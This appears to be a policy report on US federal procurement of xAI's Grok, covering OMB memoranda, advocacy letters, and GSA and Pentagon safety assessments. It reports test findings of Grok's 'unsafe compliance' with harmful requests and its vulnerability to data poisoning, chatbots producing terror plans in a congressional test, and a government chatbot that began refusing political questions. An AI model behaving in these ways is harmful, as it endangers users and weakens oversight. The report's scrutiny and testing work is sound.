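M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires agencies to test the AI that vendors offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing it, a duty that better supports the coalition's case. But the memorandum covers only contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and extensions exercised after that date. GSA had announced its agreement with xAI five days earlier. The timing may be a coincidence, since GSA was making similar deals with xAI's rivals at around the same time. The groups were asking OMB for a compliance determination under M-25-22, but the agreement itself appears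 to fall outside the memorandum.

OMB turned the executive order into instructions on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, with M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies buying a language model must get enough information from the vendor to determine whether it complies with the Unbiased AI Principles. At a minimum, they must ask for:

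- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Agencies may also ask for system prompts, bias test results and red-teaming details. For image generators, they have to follow the guidance only "where practicable". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that M-26-04 does not forbid any particular model.

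OMB was less strict about existing contracts. Agencies "should, to the extent practicable" amend them to include the new terms, at the latest before exercising an option to extend. Grok's OneGov agreement ends in March 2027, so GSA should add the terms before any extension. GSA could also negotiate a new agreement, as it did with OpenAI in September 2026 when an earlier deal was about to expire (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). A new agreement would have to include the terms from the start, unless M-26-04 had lapsed. The memo will lapse in December 2027 if OMB does not renew it.

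However, M-26-04 also applies to any "order" for a language model that an agency issues after 11 December 2025, whatever the agency wants the model for. A department that ordered Grok through OneGov in January 2026 would therefore seem to have needed the new terms even if it only wanted Grok to draft emails, although GSA's agreement was older. This was probably the best legal argument available to the coalition in February, but its letter that month cites only the two older memoranda. The groups could have asked which agencies had ordered Grok since December, what xAI had disclosed to those agencies and what the agencies had concluded.

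Public Citizen misnumbered the order in its August letter but gave the correct title, so the mistake does not affect the argument. OMB made a similar mistake in M-26-04, numbering the order 14139 in a footnote.

Agencies can make the principles stricter in their own contracts. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause under which an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The department would not have to prove intent. Contractors must test for bias, and if they fail to correct a problem in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend the feature. But the clause does not apply to contracts for managing the department's laboratories, such as Lawrence Livermore, which had been trying out Grok.

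GSA has been slower to settle its own terms. It proposed an AI clause on safeguarding data in March 2026 and revised it on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Technology companies were still objecting in August, partly to the clause's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

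None of the three memoranda binds agencies when they use AI in national security systems, although in M-26-04 OMB encourages them to apply its principles there where practicable. The exemption depends on the system rather than the department, so the Pentagon's ordinary office software is not automatically exempt. But the coalition's legal argument has little bearing on Grok's use in classified military systems, the use Public Citizen emphasised to the press in February.

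### Objections to singling out Grok

During the scandal over sexualised images, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch made a broader argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. He wrote that the government has an obligation, not just the authority, to suspend Grok pending a full review. In his view, approval is never permanent, and agencies must reassess a product when new evidence changes the risk. The claim about authority is easy to accept, but an obligation is harder to find in the memoranda, except for high-impact uses. Branch also claims that a system without "publicly verifiable safety testing" fails the government's procurement standards, but M-25-22 requires agencies to test products without requiring anyone to publish the results.

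Branch answers three objections. One is that all language models have flaws, so it is unfair to single out Grok. He replies that "governance is not comparative in that sense" and that risks in other models do not excuse Grok's failures. This is persuasive for sexualised images of children, which no agency should tolerate from any supplier. It is less persuasive for truthfulness, because every model falls short and the useful question is whether Grok is worse than the others. An agency that judged Grok only on its worst answers would have to judge its rivals the same way. At the same Senate hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, complained that ChatGPT gave left-wing answers about masks and gender-affirming care. And in November 2026 Congress's watchdog found that all four leading American chatbots had produced information that could help terrorists, according to FedScoop's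 *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

Critics might also call a suspension ideological interference with a product that conservatives like. Branch replies that procurement decisions are "not expressions of viewpoint" but assessments of risk, reliability and compliance. That describes M-25-21 well, but Executive Order 14319 explicitly tells agencies to consider ideology. Markey had the same problem at the hearing. He called the administration's bias standard "extortion" because it could push developers towards conservative views, and minutes later he asked whether it disqualified Grok. The coalition can answer this objection more easily when it concentrates on false answers and safety.

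Branch says the worry that a suspension would slow innovation "mistakes oversight and accountability for retreat", since the government would be pausing one product and could keep using others. A suspension would probably have caused little disruption, since agencies made little use of Grok and could already get its rivals cheaply. A permanent ban, which the coalition had requested in August, would do more to reduce competition among suppliers, which OMB wants agencies to encourage.

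The most important objection, which Branch does not list, is that Grok's outputs on X reveal little about the product in federal offices. Agencies may get a different system prompt, different filters and no access to posts on X. Branch argues that a system is not under control if users can predictably bypass its safeguards, but he infers that Grok fits this description from its public versions.

Tests could largely settle this. Testers would need the version that agencies use, with the same prompt and search settings. They would ask it about subjects Grok has publicly gotten wrong, such as the Holocaust, South Africa and climate change, and add pairs of questions that differ only in their political slant. They would ask each question many times, because a model's answers vary, and put the same questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. If Grok did about as well as the others, its record on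 X would be a poor reason to remove it from federal agencies. If it repeated the same falsehoods more often than they did, the coalition would have evidence that is missing from its letters.

Good test results would not rule out another unauthorised change like the one in May 2025. Agencies would also need to know who at xAI can alter the government version's prompt, who approves such changes, and whether an update to Grok on X can reach federal users. They can ask xAI for much of this under M-26-04. Kratsios told the senators the science of evaluating models was "still not complete", so even careful tests would leave some doubt. In July 2026 Public Citizen filed a Freedom of Information Act request for OMB's final records on Grok, including any determinations (*FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use*, 2026). Those records could show whether OMB had ever relied on tests of the government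 version.

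## What the government did

OMB does not appear to have answered any of the coalition's three letters, and a new federal deal for Grok followed each one. GSA announced the OneGov agreement four weeks after the August letter. In December, after the October letter, the Pentagon agreed to put Grok on its main AI platform. Three weeks after the February letter, a defence official confirmed a deal to use Grok on classified systems. Nothing suggests that the letters influenced these decisions. Several teams inside the agencies had examined Grok, and some had warned against it.

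### The request for OMB's records

On 14 July 2026, Public Citizen stopped asking OMB to act on Grok and asked to see what it had already done. It filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government documents. J.B. Branch wrote in the request that, to the group's knowledge, OMB had not released any compliance determination or completed review of Grok. Public Citizen wanted five kinds of record, going back to January 2023:

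- completed reviews and compliance determinations;
- memoranda and guidance on how agencies may use Grok;
- records of OMB's part in approving its purchase or deployment;
- messages about final OMB decisions exchanged with GSA, the White House science office, the Pentagon, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy;
- OMB's correspondence with xAI.

The request covers only final records. Agencies can often withhold drafts and internal advice, so this limit makes a refusal harder to justify. But it also means Public Citizen might not learn whether OMB staff considered suspending Grok and decided against it.

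OMB may have no determination to release, because its memoranda leave most such decisions to the agencies that use AI. If OMB answers that it has none, that would show it never formally took up the coalition's main demand.

The law gives an agency 20 working days to respond, so the deadline was about 11 August. By late August, Public Citizen had not posted a reply from OMB alongside the request. If OMB misses the deadline, the group can go to court, an option it did not have under Executive Order 14319.

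### GSA's tests

Reporters have learned of five assessments of Grok inside the government:

| Who | When | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's AI office | Under President Biden | Declined to pursue any use of Grok |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | Security concerns that other models did not raise |
| GSA's safety team and chief data officer | By September 2025 | Grok 4 usable within GSA's guidelines |
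| GSA team studying AI | By February 2026 | Tendency to comply with unsafe requests |
| Pentagon's responsible AI team | By February 2026 | Doubts about safety and ethics |

GSA's favourable assessment of Grok came just before the OneGov agreement. GSA normally ran a family of models through a set of tests and took the results to a safety board, its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had told FedScoop in August. For Grok 3 and Grok 4, the safety team and GSA's data scientists tried to reproduce the reported problems and find their cause. They also looked for systematic bias. The chief data officer's office then decided that Grok 4 was usable within the safety team's guidelines, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*.

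So GSA had done at least part of what the coalition wanted before the groups asked in October whether anyone had evaluated Grok. But the official did not say whether the team had reproduced the antisemitic posts, or what happened to Grok 3. The guidelines were also GSA's own, so passing them did not show that a model met the order's tests of truth-seeking and neutrality, which OMB had yet to turn into instructions.

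*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 27 February 2026, gave a much less favourable account. A GSA team had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety failures, which the team said "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". This meant that Grok was too ready to do harmful things when asked, at least in set-ups without extra safeguards.

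People familiar with the matter told the paper that GSA had kept Grok off USAi, its platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the platform. They did, but USAi offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Josh Gruenbaum, GSA's purchasing commissioner, defended the decision to sell Grok. He replied that the agency had evaluated xAI's models rigorously, followed its procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule", presumably meaning GSA's purchasing schedule. He did not dispute the team's findings in the statement the paper printed.

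GSA's two findings can both be right, since Grok 4 might be acceptable with filters and unsafe without them. An agency would then need to know which filters came with the version it was buying. GSA's decision to offer every department a model that it kept off its own testing platform, USAi, is harder to explain. It may have done so because it is responsible for what happens on USAi, whereas a department that orders Grok through OneGov is responsible for checking its own uses. This arrangement makes sense only if departments learn what GSA's testers found.

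### Warnings at the Pentagon and the NSA

The National Security Agency included Grok in a classified review of large language models. The review's conclusions deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok, according to people familiar with it. But the review dates from November 2024, eight months before xAI launched Grok 4, so it could not have covered the model that GSA later offered to agencies.

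During the Biden administration, officials in the Pentagon's AI office objected that Grok's training data was difficult to trace, that its safeguards were weak, and that xAI had not tried hard enough to break into its own system to find faults. The same office gave xAI a contract in July 2025. Later, a team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government ethics and standards. Johnson left in mid-February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. He only referred the paper to a LinkedIn post praising his team.

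More recent tests found Grok more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated data corrupts the material a model relies on. This is especially worrying because Grok can read X, where anyone can post. Grok 4 had already picked up the "MechaHitler" name from a web search.

Officials also found that Grok was good at imitating an adversary in war games. The compliance that worried GSA's team may help explain this, since a model that seldom refuses requests is likely to play an enemy more convincingly.

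Most of The Wall Street Journal's evidence comes from unnamed sources, some of whom may have opposed the purchase for other reasons, and the paper got no response from Musk or xAI. However, it quoted the GSA report directly, and neither Gruenbaum nor Johnson contradicted the Journal's account. FedScoop's source for the favourable finding in September was also unnamed. Branch treated the warnings as established. "Political favoritism for Elon Musk cannot substitute for independent testing," he said in Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. The Journal's account supports his point about testing better than his point about favouritism, because the Pentagon had another reason to want Grok.

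In November, Congress's watchdog published tests of whether chatbots would help with terrorism. The results do not establish whether Grok is worse than its rivals. Investigators gave each chatbot one task, either building a bomb or attacking the electrical grid, and removed the models' names from the results, FedScoop reported. All four companies said their products had improved since. The investigators tested commercial versions and did not test whether government versions complied with OMB's rules.

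### The dispute with Anthropic and the classified deal

In December 2025 the Pentagon agreed with xAI to add Grok to GenAI.mil, an AI platform it had just opened to its three million military and civilian staff. It promised them "real‑time global insights from the X platform" and a "decisive information advantage" in the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. (Trump has renamed the Defense Department the Department of War by executive order, though only Congress can change its legal name.)

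Defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January that Grok was joining the Pentagon's AI suppliers, while regulators in several countries were looking into the sexualised images on X. In the announcement, he criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, explains that he meant Anthropic. The company wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose, and xAI accepted that wording.

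At the time, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so the Pentagon would need a replacement if it dropped Claude. On 23 February, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon therefore had a reason to choose Grok that had little to do with the quality of its answers. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the department's AI strategy, told the Journal he did not believe Claude and Grok were "peers in performance" on everything the military needed.

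That same month, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued in March. In late August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, calling its designation and actions "illegal and baseless", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

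Trump had ordered Claude removed from the whole government, which is roughly what Public Citizen had wanted for Grok in August 2025. He did so because of a dispute over military use, without any finding that Claude was untruthful or partisan. The order makes it hard to argue that the administration lacked the means to act against Grok. But a Grok ban without a sound legal basis would have been risky, since xAI could have challenged it in court as Anthropic did.

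### From secret networks to office work

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, on its classified networks alongside that of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX could now bring their models onto these networks. The approvals cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon said it wanted to become an "AI-first fighting force" and help troops make better decisions. The approvals mean that the military may use Grok on these networks, but they don't show how much it uses Grok or for what purposes.

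The Pentagon had planned to add Grok to GenAI.mil in early 2026 but did so only on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT. The version there, "Starshield AI's Grok for Government", can handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Department of War listed uses such as market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management, and said that adding Grok would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. That concern was reasonable, as Google's Gemini had been the only model on the platform for almost nine months. Lopez wrote in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion".

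More than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by then, but Grok had only just arrived, so the figure doesn't measure demand for it. The August announcement leaves out the live feed from X that the Pentagon had promised in December. The omission may not mean that the department dropped the feed, but if it did, extremist posts have one less way to influence Grok's answers.

GenAI.mil is arguably more relevant to the coalition's legal case than the classified networks, because the exemption for national security systems may not cover it. If OMB's memoranda apply to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon should have obtained documents from xAI showing how Grok complies with the Unbiased AI Principles. The Pentagon mentioned neither the principles nor any test of Grok's accuracy when it announced the launch.

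### Senator Warren's questions

On 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the committee that oversees the Pentagon, sent Hegseth ten questions and requests about the classified agreement. Warren (2026) asked for a copy and for the department's communications with Musk and xAI. She asked what would stop Grok from leaking secrets and protect it from data poisoning, and whether the Pentagon had made xAI fix the problems that GSA, the NSA and Johnson had raised. She also asked whether the military planned to use Grok in critical operations, what would prevent it from contributing to targeting errors, and whether the department had put Grok through the usual testing for military purchases.

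Warren took her account of the internal warnings from the Journal, so her letter does not independently confirm them. She also raised a privacy concern, citing a BBC report that hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations had appeared in Google search results in 2025.

Senator Warren gave Hegseth until 30 March to reply. No answer appears to be public. In another letter, dated 2 July, she complained that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI tools and had not told Congress how it was using them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A senator in the minority can do little to force a reply. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and can use committee subpoenas.

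### Grok's position in December 2026

By early December 2026, Grok was available on GenAI.mil, approved for classified networks and in use on America.gov, the government's chatbot for the public. GSA does not appear to have added Grok to USAi since the Journal found it missing in February. Neither GSA nor OMB appears to have published an evaluation of Grok, and the coalition does not seem to have sent a fourth letter.

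Joe Gebbia, the US chief design officer, says about 40 million people use a government website every day (*The Trump Administration Launched An AI-Powered America.gov*, International Business Times, 2026). The America.gov chatbot draws its answers from about 29,000 of these sites and links to the pages it used. For now it only provides information, but it is due to handle applications for services such as Medicare and passports in 2027.

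On the day the site opened, reporters from the Associated Press asked its chatbot about the 2020 election. It contradicted Trump, replying that official sources showed no widespread fraud that had changed the outcome. Stan recounted that the chatbot began refusing political questions later that day, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The accurate answer slightly supports the argument that Grok's posts on X are a poor guide to its behaviour in government. But Gemini also powers the site, and nobody outside the project knows which model wrote the reply.

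The coalition had asked OMB to suspend Grok, but OMB is helping to extend America.gov, a service that depends on Grok. OMB has until 28 December to tell agencies how to connect their online services to the site.

The OneGov agreement runs until March 2027, and GSA has not announced a renewal. When GSA replaced OpenAI's expiring deal in September, it switched from a nominal price to charges based on use, Will reported. On similar terms, agencies would have to decide whether Grok was worth paying for, and few civilian offices have shown much interest in it. GSA also issued an AI purchasing policy that it can use in new contracts before it completes formal rulemaking, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It could therefore set stricter conditions for Grok in a new agreement without waiting for OMB to answer the coalition.
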